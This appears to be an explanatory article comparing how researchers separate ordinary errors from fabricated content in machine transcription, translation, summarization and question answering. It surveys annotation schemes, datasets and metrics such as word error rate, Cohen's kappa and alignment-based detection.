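# Where ordinary error ends and fabrication begins in the outputs of generative models

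## The four tasks and the terms used to compare them

Generative models are machine-learning systems that produce text, images or sound. Those that produce text can transcribe speech, translate, summarize documents and answer questions, and they make mistakes at all four tasks. Many are ordinary errors, in which the model gets wrong something that was in its input or that it learned in training, as when a transcript replaces a word with one that sounds like it. Others look like fabrication, meaning that the model seems to have invented the content. Researchers usually call this "hallucination", although some writers use that word for any false output. Specialists in each task have their own criterion for separating error from fabrication, and some researchers deny that the two can be separated.

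### One sentence through four tasks

The example below and the outputs in the table are invented to show the contrast. A speaker says "The clinic moved to Harlow Street in March." One program transcribes the recording, and another translates the sentence into French. A third program summarizes a one-page notice from the clinic that contains the same sentence. Somebody then asks a chatbot when the clinic moved to Harlow Street, without giving it the notice.

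| Task | Ordinary error | Fabrication |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | The clinic moved to Harrow Street in March. | The clinic moved to Harlow Street in March after the fire. |
| Translation | La clinique a déménagé rue Harlow en mai. ("in May") | Le conseil a voté le budget hier soir. ("The council passed the budget last night.") |
| Summary | The clinic moved away from Harlow Street in March. | The clinic moved to Harlow Street in March because its lease had run out. |
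| Answer | It moved in April. | It moved on 9 June 2011, when Dr. Ellen Marsh opened the new building. |

In the first three rows, a reader can trace each ordinary error to the words it garbles. "Harrow" sounds like "Harlow", and "mai" replaces "mars". A reader cannot do this for the fabrications, because the speaker said nothing after "March", the French sentence shares nothing with its source, and the notice gives no reason for the move.

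The answers are harder to sort because an ordinary error and an invention can have the same wording. "April" is an ordinary error if the training text included news of the move and the model produced the wrong month. If the training text never mentioned the clinic, "April" is a guess, and as much an invention as Dr. Marsh. The distinction depends on the model's parametric knowledge, which is the information stored in its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) rather than in its input.

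A transcript can be just as unclear about whether an error is a mishearing or a fabrication. Suppose the speaker says "Harlow Street" and the transcript reads "The clinic moved to Harley Street in March." The names sound similar, so this could be a mishearing. But Harley Street in London is famous for its private doctors, and a model that has just written "clinic" might produce the name with little help from the audio.

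### What each task supplies as a reference

A reference is what people judge an output against. For a transcript it is the audio, for a translation the source text, and for a summary the document. For an answer to a question asked on its own, the only reference is the facts of the world. These references constrain the output to very different degrees. The audio determines nearly every word of a transcript. A source text determines the meaning of a translation but leaves the wording open, and a document allows many summaries. The world contains far more facts than any annotator (a person who labels outputs) can look up.

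The same words can be correct when judged against one reference and wrong when judged against another. Suppose the clinic's lease really had run out. The summary that mentions the lease would still add something the notice does not support, but the same sentence would correctly answer someone who asked why the clinic moved. Or suppose the speaker misspoke and the move happened in April. A transcript with "April" in it would then give the correct month, but it would still be a bad transcript because the speaker didn't say "April".

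*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) defines hallucination relative to whatever "world" a task takes as its standard, and gives a similar example. A model receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, and a user asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher might call that reply a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a question-answering researcher might accept it because it is true.

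Studies do not always make clear which reference they used. *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 64 human evaluations of hallucination from 2019 to 2024. Most compared the output with the model's input, and only seven used outside knowledge. Question answering had the widest mix of references. In 11 papers, it was unclear what the annotators had checked the outputs against, which makes any hallucination rate in those papers very hard to interpret.

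When the reference is a text, researchers often divide hallucinations into intrinsic and extrinsic, as *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji et al., 2022) does. Intrinsic content contradicts the source, like the summary in which the clinic moved away from Harlow Street. Extrinsic content adds something that the source neither supports nor contradicts, like the lease, and it may well be true. This division does not match the one between error and fabrication. For example, the claim that the clinic had closed for good would be intrinsic because it contradicts the notice, but no misreading of a word in the notice would explain it.

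A literally true statement can still mislead. *Defining hallucination is not straightforward* (Reiter, 2025) cites a basketball report in which Marc Gasol led the Grizzlies with 18 points and Isaiah Thomas "added" 15. Thomas did score 15, but for the opposing team. Reiter would count any statement that leads the reader to believe something false as a hallucination, which is a broader definition than most.

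### How the models generate text

Models for all four tasks typically write one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the input and the text so far. The software then takes the most probable token, or draws one at random according to the probabilities, and adds it to the text. The cycle repeats until the model produces an end marker. For an input x and an output of T tokens, the probability of the whole output is a product:

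P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × P(y_T | y₁, …, y_{T−1}, x)

Each factor depends on the input and on the tokens already written. If the input is noise or silence, the earlier tokens can still make some continuation likely, and the result can be fluent. No step in the cycle checks a claim against the world. NIST's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024), a companion to the US standards agency's 2023 framework for managing AI risks, therefore treats false output as a natural result of the design, since the same process of predicting the next token can produce accurate or inaccurate text.

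Many transcription and translation models have two parts, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns the input (source words or short slices of sound) into a series of vectors, which are lists of numbers that each represent one position in its context. The decoder generates the output. *Encoder-Decoder Models and Attention* (2022), a set of lecture slides, also lists summarization, question answering and dialogue among the uses of this design.

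Attention connects the encoder and the decoder. Before each new token, the decoder assigns weights that add up to 1 to the encoder's vectors and takes their weighted average. When the decoder writes "mars", one would expect much of the weight to fall on "March". The weights may therefore show, imperfectly, where a word came from. Most chatbots have only a decoder. The prompt and the answer form one sequence, and attention covers the earlier tokens in it.

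### Measures of error and agreement

Speech researchers score a transcript by its word error rate (WER), which is the number of substituted, inserted and deleted words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. The clinic sentence has eight words, so substituting "Harrow" for "Harlow" gives a WER of 1/8, or 12.5%. A transcript that instead began "The private clinic", inserting a word nobody spoke, would also score 12.5%, because WER counts wrong words regardless of where they came from.

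Human annotators can record more, and some mark a span, the stretch of words they consider wrong or invented. Of the 64 evaluations Schmidtová and colleagues surveyed, 28 sorted outputs into categories, 14 used a rating scale and 12 used spans. Spans are informative, but annotators may draw them differently. One may mark "because its lease had run out" and another only "lease", though both have noticed the same invention.

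Annotators may also grade an error's severity, meaning how much it changes the meaning or harms the user. Reiter compares two false statements in the summary of a medical consultation. Wrongly stating that the patient vomited may change the treatment, but wrongly stating that the patient's wife vomited probably has no effect. MQM, a scheme for evaluating translations, grades errors as major, minor or neutral. Severity depends on how the text is used as well as on its content. "Harrow Street" would send patients to the wrong address, while the invented fire might do no harm.

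Whether annotators agree is a matter for a separate statistic, because two people who label at random will agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two annotators each label 10 of 100 outputs as fabricated, with five outputs in common. They agree on those five and on 85 others, so observed agreement is 0.90. Chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, and kappa is 0.08/0.18, or about 0.44. When fabrications are rare, annotators can reach 90% raw agreement and still often disagree about which outputs are fabricated. Krippendorff's alpha serves the same purpose for more than two annotators and for ordered labels such as severity grades. It can treat confusing minor with major as a smaller disagreement than confusing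 neutral with major. Of the 64 evaluations in the survey, 27 reported no agreement statistic. Only two reported low agreement, and Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that studies with poor agreement did not report it.

Research on causes needs tools that look inside the model. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, to predict some property of the output, such as whether an answer is false. Researchers often score probes and other detectors by AUROC, the chance that the detector gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A fabrication detector with an AUROC of 0.8 would score a random fabricated output above a random non-fabricated one 80% of the time. The number of false alarms a user would face also depends on where the user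 sets the threshold and how common fabrications are.

### "Hallucination", "confabulation" and "fabrication"

The vocabulary grew out of early work on neural machine translation. In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017), Koehn and Knowles gave systems text unlike their training data and got fluent sentences unrelated to the source, such as "Take heed of your own souls" where the correct translation was "Look around you". They warned that such "hallucinated content" would mislead users who wanted the gist of a text. In *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (2018), which later work cites under co-author Katherine Lee's name, Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues called translations "hallucinations" if they were "completely untethered from the source material", which sounds like a separate kind of output. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*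 (2021), Raunak and colleagues placed hallucinations at the extreme end of translation failures, which sounds more like a single scale. Summarization researchers meanwhile applied the word to single phrases that the document did not support, even true ones. Liu and colleagues recount that, as language models improved, the word spread to fluent text that is wrong about the world and, more recently, to unfaithful actions by AI agents.

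The word "hallucination" also drew objections, many of them from medicine. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, pointed out that a hallucination is a sensory experience without a stimulus, and that language models have no senses. They preferred "confabulation", the clinical word for producing a false memory without intent to deceive. NIST adopted it in 2024 for confidently stated false content, including output that departs from the input. A footnote records complaints that "hallucination" and "fabrication" both attribute human traits to software. Vannacci (2026), in *Borrowing Carefully*, also argues for "confabulation". Those who use the word disagree about its meaning. De Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, exclude wrong answers that a model learned from faulty training data, while Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026),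 in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, reserve it for confident errors that persist through every rephrasing of the question. Others use "fabrication". Emsley (2023), in *ChatGPT*, an editorial in a schizophrenia journal, called the outputs "fabrications and falsifications". *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* used the word more narrowly, for cited works that do not exist, and the medical review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* used it for nonexistent sources, data, documents and testimonies. When Venkit and colleagues surveyed researchers for a 2024 paper, 40.46% preferred "fabrication", according to Kim and colleagues, who do not give the number of respondents.

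### Where the positions divide

Whatever terms are used, there is still disagreement about whether fabrications and ordinary errors are two kinds of output. The positions divide on three questions. The first is whether people who see the same output and the same reference classify it the same way. The second is whether fabrications do more damage than ordinary errors, or whether the severity of harm doesn't follow that distinction. The third is whether the two have different causes. If "Harley Street" came from a misheard vowel, the model was still using the audio when it went wrong. If the name came from the word "clinic" and a great deal of text about London doctors, the audio had little influence. It is disputed whether that difference exists inside real models and whether anyone can detect it.

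## Speech recognition: text with no counterpart in the sound

Of the four tasks, error is easiest to separate from fabrication in speech recognition, because the transcript can be checked against a recording. Anyone who doubts a word can replay that moment and listen for a sound that could have produced it, without knowing the subject or interpreting what the speaker meant.

*Hallucination Benchmark for Speech Foundation Models* (Koudounas, La Quatra and colleagues, 2025) includes two transcripts of a test recording of the sentence "queuing is something the British excel at." Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognizer, produced "kiwi means something that bridges excel ads." Qwen2-Audio, a language model that accepts sound as input, produced "kids are talking by the door." Neither transcript would be useful to a reader, but a listener can match "kiwi" to "queuing" and "bridges" to "British", while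 nothing in the second transcript matches what the speaker said. Researchers who define fabrication as text with no counterpart in the sound would call the first transcript a string of ordinary errors and the second a fabrication.

The contrast between mishearing and fabrication is even clearer when the audio contains no speech. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) give "the sky" recognized as "this guy" as a typical phonetic error. The two phrases have nearly the same sounds, divided in a different place. The researchers also ran Whisper on 301,317 recordings of everyday sounds, noise and silence, after removing all music and every file whose tags suggested a human voice. Whisper produced text for 40.3% of them. Because there was no speech to mishear, all of that text counted as hallucination, without anyone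 having to judge how closely it resembled spoken words.

The particular sound seemed to have little influence on the words. When Barański and colleagues cut or extended 200 of the recordings to fixed lengths, at most 31% of the resulting texts matched what Whisper had produced for the original file. A small exception is "Meow", which made up about 0.5% of all the texts. If it came from recordings of cats, it had a counterpart in the sound even though nobody had spoken.

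### From "phonetic or semantic" to "phonetic"

This work uses a definition from *Hallucinations in Neural Automatic Speech Recognition* (Frieske and Shi, 2024), in which a hallucinatory output "does not have phonetic or semantic connection with the source utterance", though it is often fluent. The paper gives "miller made her" for "millimeter" as an example of a phonetic error. In its example of a hallucination, a sentence about Captain Lake not looking like a London dandy becomes a request to let Annabel ask a woman whether she sees what somebody is holding. Barański and colleagues (2025) accepted the definition but found it problematic because both connections are difficult to estimate. They avoided this problem by using recordings without speech.

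Frieske and Shi did not measure the phonetic connection either. They compared the meaning of the output with that of the correct transcript by cosine similarity, a score for how closely the vectors representing two texts point in the same direction. They classed an output as a hallucination if its similarity fell below 0.2, its WER exceeded 30%, and its perplexity stayed below 200. Perplexity measures how improbable a language model finds a text, so a low value suggests fluency. They also tried comparing syllables, but gave up because long sentences came out as similar whatever they meant. Under their test, a short recording of "the sky" transcribed as "this guy" could be classed as a hallucination even though the two phrases sound almost identical.

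*HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026) is a dataset of transcripts in which human annotators marked the hallucinations. The annotators' instructions omitted the semantic part of the definition and defined a hallucination as an output, or a fragment of an output, with "no phonetic correspondence with the content of the audio signal".

The HALAS definition reclassifies many errors. Under Frieske and Shi's older formula, an output was a hallucination only if it lacked a connection to the speech in both sound and meaning. Suppose a transcript of the clinic sentence has "relocated" where the speaker said "moved". The older formula would not make this a hallucination, because the meaning survives, but the HALAS definition makes it a fabrication because "relocated" sounds nothing like "moved". The reverse can happen with sound-alikes that have an unrelated meaning. The 2024 thresholds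 might flag "this guy" as a hallucination, whereas a HALAS annotator should leave it unmarked.

The words "or a fragment" matter as much as the missing "semantic", because inventions often appear inside accurate transcripts. *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026) repeats a case from the 2024 study *Careless Whisper* in which Whisper correctly transcribed a sentence about an illness and then added that the speaker "took Hyperactivated Antibiotics". A test of the whole output could pass that transcript because most of it is accurate, but an annotator who marks spans can mark the addition alone.

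Dropping meaning from the definition makes sense because a recognizer's job is to record what somebody said, and a paraphrase fails to do that even when it is harmless. But the resulting category includes both "relocated" and the antibiotics, so harm has to be graded separately. Unlike HALAS, *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) still required invented content to be fluent, and its annotators marked 142 of 1,950 outputs as hallucinations under that definition. Gibberish that matches nothing in the audio would be a hallucination in HALAS but not in that paper.

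### How the annotators marked HALAS

The recordings come from Earnings-22, a collection of corporate earnings calls with speakers from 27 countries. Barański and colleagues ran seven recognizers, four versions of Whisper and three Nvidia models, on all 57,390 segments. For each segment, they compared every pair of transcripts, using one as the reference for the other, and averaged the WERs. They sent the segments with the most disagreement to the annotators first, on the theory that models disagree where the audio is hard and that hard audio provokes hallucinations.

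Because of that choice, the dataset can be used to study fabrications but not to estimate how common they are. Hallucinations appeared in 21.4% to 43.8% of outputs, depending on the model, and Barański and colleagues say that these are not rates for ordinary use.

Ten paid annotators marked the transcripts. They first listened to each segment and excluded it if it contained no speech, several people talking at once, or mostly a language other than English. HALAS therefore omits the easiest cases, words transcribed from silence, and the annotators had to apply the definition to real speech. For each model's transcript, the annotator listened again and marked any words that met the definition. Two annotators handled each file independently, with close initial agreement (a kappa of 0.87), and a third resolved disagreements.

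The annotators marked the outputs against the audio, not against the transcripts supplied with Earnings-22, which they often found to be wrong. If a human transcriber had left out a spoken word that the model included, comparing the two texts would make the correct word look invented. The arbitrator rechecked and corrected all the transcripts.

In doing so, the arbitrator marked 14% of the examples as inaudible, meaning that the speech was not clearly discernible. Barański and colleagues had already discarded the segments that Earnings-22 itself tagged that way, so somebody had previously thought these recordings audible. The share would presumably be lower in a sample not chosen for its difficulty. Still, it seriously qualifies the claim that anyone can settle the matter by replaying the recording, since for these segments "no counterpart in the sound" can only mean none that the listeners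 could hear.

The criterion partly works on inaudible speech. A listener who cannot make out a one-second mumble can still reject a twenty-word transcript of it, because nobody could say that many words in a second. If the transcript has only two words, the listener can neither match them to the sound nor rule them out. A listener who must either mark the words or leave them unmarked then has to give an answer that the recording does not support.

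### Why word error rate cannot draw the line

Annotators are needed to identify fabrications because fabrications don't reliably produce a higher WER, the standard measure of a transcript's quality, than ordinary errors do. As the clinic sentence showed, a misheard word and an invented one raise WER by the same amount. In a sentence of sixteen words, either gives a WER of 1/16, or 6.25%.

A WER of 6.25% is also the lowest at which Barański and colleagues report hallucinations in HALAS. At higher values, the WERs of transcripts with and without hallucinations overlap heavily. Only transcripts with very long inventions can be clearly distinguished by WER, at 200% and above. (WER can exceed 100% because a transcript can contain more wrong words than the speaker said.) Measures based on characters or meaning did not reliably separate the two groups either. The best reached an AUROC of 0.81, which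 is well above chance, but any threshold would still misclassify many transcripts.

Whole test sets can also have similar word error rates but different hallucination rates. In *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift*, Atwany, Waheed and colleagues (2025) tested Whisper large-v3 on recordings from the US Supreme Court and on medical consultations. Its WER was 18.8% on the court recordings and 19.2% on the consultations. By the paper's measure, its hallucination rates were 15.4% and 4.5%, respectively.

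WER also depends on how the reference transcript is edited. Mei and colleagues tested six commercial services on speech from people with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage, who often repeat or break off words. Whisper did significantly better than Amazon's service with an almost verbatim reference, but significantly worse when they removed fillers, fragments and repetitions from the texts.

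### Four scores, or a language model as judge

Koudounas and colleagues replace the single error rate with four scores in a benchmark called SHALLOW. All four compare the output with the correct transcript. The lexical score gives the most weight to inserted words:

LF = 0.5 × r_i + 0.3 × r_s + 0.2 × r_d

Here r_i is the number of inserted words divided by the length of the output, and r_s and r_d are the numbers of substituted and deleted words, each divided by the length of the transcript. For the phonetic score, software converts both texts into codes for their approximate pronunciation and averages three measures of the distance between the codes. The morphological score covers grammar and sentence structure, and the semantic score covers changes in meaning.

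In one example constructed by Koudounas and colleagues, the output adds "with magical stones" to "They are playing chess outside". Three of the output's eight words are insertions, so the lexical score is 0.5 × 3/8, or about 0.19. The phonetic score is 0.31, the morphological score 0.15 and the semantic score 0.29. In another example, "I went to the retirement party" becomes "I bent to the retirement party". One of the six words is a substitution, so the lexical score is 0.3 × 1/6, or 0.05. The phonetic score is 0.04.

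So far the scores behave as one would hope, although "phonetic fabrication" is a confusing name for a score that is lowest when the wrong word sounds like the right one. But "I leaned the kitchen" for "I cleaned the kitchen" gets a phonetic score of 0.31, the same as the magical stones. One of the three distances compares the codes position by position, and losing the first consonant shifts everything after it. The lexical score had a correlation of 0.98 with WER on the constructed sentences, so it adds little to the measure it was meant to improve on. SHALLOW is better understood as a way to describe errors than as a way to separate ordinary errors from fabrications. Koudounas and colleagues deliberately keep the four scores separate and set no threshold for fabrication.

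Atwany and colleagues do separate hallucinations from other errors, but they leave the decision to a language model. GPT-4o mini receives the correct transcript and the recognizer's output, but not the audio, and labels the output as a hallucination, another error or no error. The hallucination error rate is the share of all outputs labeled as hallucinations. The prompt defines hallucination as fabricated content, invented context or a significant change of meaning, and excludes phonetic errors. These rules can conflict. In a real error from the SHALLOW study, "I feel pain in my knee" was transcribed as "I feel pain in my neck". The words sound similar, but the error changes the diagnosis, and the prompt doesn't specify which rule takes precedence.

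Two human annotators labeled 500 outputs, most of them badly wrong. They gave the same label 71% of the time, and the judge matched a human 60% of the time. Atwany and colleagues acknowledge that the judgments may be subjective where the boundaries between errors are unclear.

The table shows where the written rules of each scheme lead for four borderline outputs.

| Output | HALAS | Frieske and Shi | Atwany and colleagues | Koudounas and colleagues |
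|---|---|---|---|---|
| A different word with the same meaning | Fabrication | Ordinary error | No error | Substitution, low semantic score |
| A filler that nobody said | Fabrication | Ordinary error, if the rest matches | Ordinary error or no error | Not counted as an insertion |
| Extra copies of a phrase spoken once | "Looping" | "Oscillation", a separate type | "Oscillation" if nonsensical | Insertions |
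| A missing "not" | Nothing to mark | Ordinary error | Hallucination or ordinary error | High semantic score |

The last row shows a gap in the HALAS definition, at least for anyone concerned with harm. When a recognizer turns "I can not rotate my neck" into "I can rotate my neck", the transcript reverses the patient's meaning. But every word in it has a counterpart in the sound, so the definition does not count the error as fabrication.

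Jasiński, Barański and colleagues (2026), in *From Text Metrics to Model Internals*, show how much a model that judges meaning can disagree with annotators who judge sound. They gave Atwany and colleagues' prompt to GPT-4o mini and tested it on HALAS. The model flagged 62.6% of the outputs that the annotators had marked, but the annotators had marked only 30.1% of the outputs it flagged. The disagreement is partly due to the weakness of a small model from 2024, since a newer model with better instructions did considerably better. The definitions must also contribute, because they treat paraphrases and fillers differently even when applied perfectly.

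The same experiments provide the best evidence for checking transcripts against the audio. Jasiński and colleagues compared a language-model judge, a classifier based on text measures, and a detector that reads Whisper's internal states. All three missed 12% of the hallucinations, almost always single inserted words such as "was" or "the". The researchers call these hallucinations "indistinguishable without the audio signal". A sentence with an extra "the" usually reads well, so only someone listening to the recording would know the speaker never said it.

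### Mumbled speech, fillers and loops

A plausible guess at mumbled speech is the hardest case for the position. Suppose the speaker's voice trails off after "Harlow Street" and the recognizer adds "in March" because clinics' announcements usually give a month. If the speaker did say "in March", the words have a counterpart in the sound and count as correct, even if the model barely used the audio, because the criterion is only whether the text matches the recording.

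When the guess is wrong, it is hard to decide how closely it must resemble the speech to count as an ordinary error. Atwany and colleagues report a medical recording in which "probably I I had asthma" became "What about Erasmus?" Human annotators called this a hallucination. But "Erasmus" shares much of its sound with "had asthma", and an annotator following the HALAS instructions might well mark only "What about". Even "kids", in the transcript about the door, begins with the same consonant as "queuing". The HALAS annotators had examples to guide them, but the definition sets no minimum degree of resemblance.

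A defender of the criterion can fairly reply that chance resemblances do not last through a long invention. One word may share a consonant with the audio by accident, but six words in a row will not keep matching its syllables and rhythm. The reply is weak for single words, though, and many of the most frequent hallucinations in HALAS are as short as "you", "okay" and "the".

Fillers are mostly easy to judge, because replaying the recording will usually settle whether the speaker said "um". The difficulty comes from the written reference. Mei and colleagues quote a speaker with aphasia whose sentence contains two broken-off attempts at "he", a repeated "he", an "um" and a repeated "they were". They list five defensible ways to write it down, the shortest being "He wanted to, they were having a ball." All six people with aphasia who answered their question about transcription style preferred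 the shortest, as the closest to what they would have meant. If that version is the reference, a recognizer that writes "um" has inserted a word, even though its output matches the audio. This is a strong argument for the HALAS procedure.

A phrase that the speaker said once but the recognizer wrote several times is harder to classify. Barański and colleagues (2025) classed such loops as hallucinations, giving the example "New York City City of New York City of New York". Each copy resembles a sound in the recording, but that sound occurs only once. The extra copies are therefore inventions only if every phrase in the transcript needs its own stretch of audio, and it is unclear whether "phonetic correspondence" requires this.

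HALAS uses separate tags, "looping" for repetitions of something the speaker said and "looping hallucination" for repetitions of something the speaker never said. How one classifies the first group makes little difference to the totals in HALAS, because loops of either kind appear in only 1.1% of outputs on average. It matters more for recordings without speech, where loops made up 9.1% of the texts and there was no spoken phrase to repeat.

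## Translation: text detached from the source

Translation researchers separate error from fabrication by meaning, because a translation need not sound like its source. A mistranslation renders part of the source badly, while a fabrication corresponds to nothing in the source. If a French translation of the clinic sentence has "rue Baker" for "Harlow Street", that is an ordinary error, because it is still a rendering of the street name. In a transcript, "Baker" would be a fabrication under the HALAS definition, because it sounds nothing like "Harlow".

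Detachment also comes in degrees. A HALAS annotator can check each word for a matching sound in the recording. But translators merge, split and reorder words, and even a perfect translation contains some words with no separate counterpart in the source, such as the "a" in "a déménagé" ("moved"). People who judge translations therefore assess whether the source supports all, most, a little or none of the content.

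### Oscillating and detached translations

In *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022) set out the categories that later studies build on. They trained a German-to-English model and ran it on about 1.3 million clean sentences held out from training. Hallucinations are rare on such text, so they used automatic detectors to pick out 3,415 likely bad translations and hired two professional translators to classify them. The translators judged that 2,048 were correct, 1,073 contained ordinary errors and 294 were hallucinations. Of the hallucinations, 86 were oscillatory, 90 strongly detached and 118 fully detached.

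The first three examples in the table come from the study, and the last two adapt the clinic sentence.

| Category | Source | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Oscillatory hallucination | A German definition of "aporia" | "Aporia is the name of aporia, which is the name of aporia." |
| Strongly detached hallucination | A complaint about the price of bus and subway tickets, with Stockholm singled out | A statement that the hotel is in central Stockholm, "close to the train station" |
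| Fully detached hallucination | An invitation to go up to the rooms, open the windows and marvel at the view | "The staff were very friendly and helpful." |
| Undergeneration (ordinary error) | The clinic moved to Harlow Street in March. | La clinique a déménagé. ("The clinic moved.") |
| Mistranslated name or date (ordinary error) | The clinic moved to Harlow Street in March. | La clinique a déménagé rue Harlow en mai. ("in May") |

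Undergeneration means leaving out part of the source. Some earlier researchers had called it hallucination, but Guerreiro and colleagues did not. They also excluded wrong names and dates, which can be critical errors in practice, because these are still mistranslations of something in the source.

Earlier work had assumed that fluent hallucinations bear no relation to their source. Guerreiro and colleagues found that many keep part of it, as the second example keeps Stockholm, and added the "strongly detached" category for these. The boundary between that category and ordinary error is harder to define. *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* (2022), which uses the same dataset, describes strong detachment as a "significant proportion" of unsupported output, so classifying a translation still requires a judgment about what proportion is significant.

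Full detachment is much easier to recognize, partly because the model produces the same sentence for unrelated sources. A German phrase about mobile phones that can do everything except laundry and vacuuming also became "The staff were very friendly and helpful." In *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026), Vasileva and Sim report finding that sentence 104 times when they reused the data. A sentence produced for so many different sources can hardly be a translation of any of them.

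Oscillation fits the criterion less well. The word "aporia" is in the German sentence, and the output repeats it too many times, much as a looping transcript repeats a phrase the speaker said once. Guerreiro and colleagues note that oscillatory outputs can also be fully or partly detached, but they had too few examples to divide them this way.

All of these labels describe the text. Guerreiro and colleagues measured only whether professional translators could find a detached sentence's content in the source. They did not measure whether the model used the source while it produced the sentence.

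### HalOmi's three questions

Applying a category such as "strongly detached" requires a way to decide whether a wrong word is a bad rendering or an invention. Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023) provide one in *HalOmi*, a dataset covering 18 translation directions. Sixteen pair English with Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian, Spanish, Kashmiri, Manipuri and Yoruba, and the other two are between Spanish and Yoruba. Each direction has between 144 and 197 translations, all produced by a small version of NLLB-200, Meta's multilingual model. Many were chosen because detectors had scored them badly.

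Annotators mark hallucinated words in the translation and omitted words in the source. For a wrong word, they consider the source words it might correspond to and ask:

1. Do the two words fall into a common category of meaning?
2. Do they have some semantic connection?
3. Is there a reasonable theory of how one came to be associated with the other?

A word is a hallucination if the answer to all three questions is no, and a mistranslation if any answer is yes. "Mai" for "March" is a mistranslation because both are months, so the answer to the first question is yes. If the French added that the clinic's lease had run out, "lease" would be a hallucination because all three answers would be no.

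Some in the industry use the word "hallucination" more loosely. Unbabel's help page *What is a translation hallucination and how do I deal with them* lists a German translation in which "Georgia" and "Armenia" became "Germany" and "Switzerland". All four are countries, so an annotator following the HalOmi guidelines would call this a mistranslation without reaching the second question.

Annotators who follow the three questions give the model the benefit of the doubt, especially on the third. In one HalOmi example, an English sentence credits a hockey player with two goals and two assists in a win over Atlanta. The Chinese translation means roughly that he won two awards in a game in Atlanta, but did not get any awards. The annotators marked only the second half as hallucinated. They left "two awards" unmarked, presumably because a player can be credited with awards as well as goals. An equally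 generous annotator could trace the "train station" in the Stockholm example to the subway in its source, which would make that translation less detached than it looks. Whether text counts as detached therefore depends on how readily an annotator thinks of a connection.

Dale and colleagues tried to control this with a qualification test. Its 15 items included nine hallucinations of different sizes and five mistranslations, so candidates had to tell the two apart. A candidate who failed twice could not work on the project.

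The number of marked words then determines each sentence's grade. One or two hallucinated words make a "word-level" hallucination, three or more make a partial one, and a full hallucination includes every word except perhaps one or two. Omissions have the same three grades, based on the words marked in the source. A German fragment about accepting only verified documents was translated as "It's just that I'm not sure what I'm saying", which is both a full hallucination and a full omission. Most full hallucinations in the dataset are also full omissions, since a sentence that translates nothing in the source omits all of it.

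The grades are clear for long sentences but can overlap for very short ones. A translation consisting of two invented words fits both the "word-level" and the "full" description, although the guidelines say that the levels do not overlap. More importantly, the grades measure how much text is detached, not how far it departs from the source's meaning. Dale and colleagues acknowledge this when they discuss partial hallucinations that still fall within the range of possible translations, and ask "what does it really mean to have a hallucinated translation?"

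### Small additions by language models

That question has become more pressing as general-purpose language models have taken over translation work. *Challenging Multilingual LLMs* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that leading language models hallucinate on almost none of the sentences in the older datasets. Their errors are often harder to see. Vasileva and Sim, of the translation company Language Weaver, noticed that their quality-estimation software was rating some translations "Good" when the correct label was "Adequate". Human translators confirmed that the software was failing to detect fluent additions.

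Vasileva and Sim call all such material "overgeneration" and reserve "confabulation" for the fabricated part. They keep the oscillatory and detached categories from earlier work. Their partially detached output, which is fluent but contains chunks not in the source, resembles what Guerreiro and colleagues called strongly detached. Their one new category, minimally detached output, is largely correct, with a couple of added words that suit the context.

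Vasileva and Sim's example of minimal detachment is an English sentence that begins "The acceleration of its nuclear and ballistic missile program" and calls this a threat to world peace without naming a country. The Dutch translation adds one, referring to "het nucleaire en ballistische raketprogramma van Noord-Korea" (North Korea's nuclear and ballistic missile program). They class the addition as a hallucination and warn that it could be politically insensitive.

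On the strictest reading, naming the country is a fabrication, because the source has only "its" and other countries have had nuclear and missile programs. But "its" must refer to some country, and a model that had seen an earlier sentence about Pyongyang would be making an ordinary inference from context. If the Dutch reader won't see that earlier sentence, naming the country is a helpful clarification, and a human translator might do the same. The Dutch words are identical in all three cases. Choosing between them requires knowing which country the author meant and what text the model was given, and neither is in the sentence pair.

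The HalOmi questions do not establish that the Dutch translation is a fabrication. "Its" and "North Korea's" are semantically connected because both identify whose program it is, and there is an obvious explanation of how one led to the other. An annotator could reasonably call the Dutch an over-specific rendering of the pronoun. The invented lease is a different kind of case because it corresponds to nothing in its source.

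Minimal detachment has not everywhere replaced the older kind, in which the output is unrelated to the source. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) tested language models on translation from languages with little training data. For Dinka and Kanuri, hallucinations were common, and in many cases every translation in the test set of medical conversations was hallucinated. Some outputs were random, and others were on the right topic but unrelated to the sentence. Others translated the sentence and then added to it, sometimes by only a couple of words, and a few built a whole passage around one key word from the source.

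### The alignment test

Vasileva and Sim tried to detect small additions with word alignment, in which software pairs each word of a translation with the source word or words that it renders. Their aligner, AwesomeAlign, does this by comparing vectors that represent the words in both languages. The test then has two steps:

1. Go through the translation in order and find the words that have no partner in the source.
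2. If *n* or more of these stand next to each other, flag them as a detached chunk.

Vasileva and Sim set *n* at 2 or 3. A single unpartnered word is too common in good translations to mean much.

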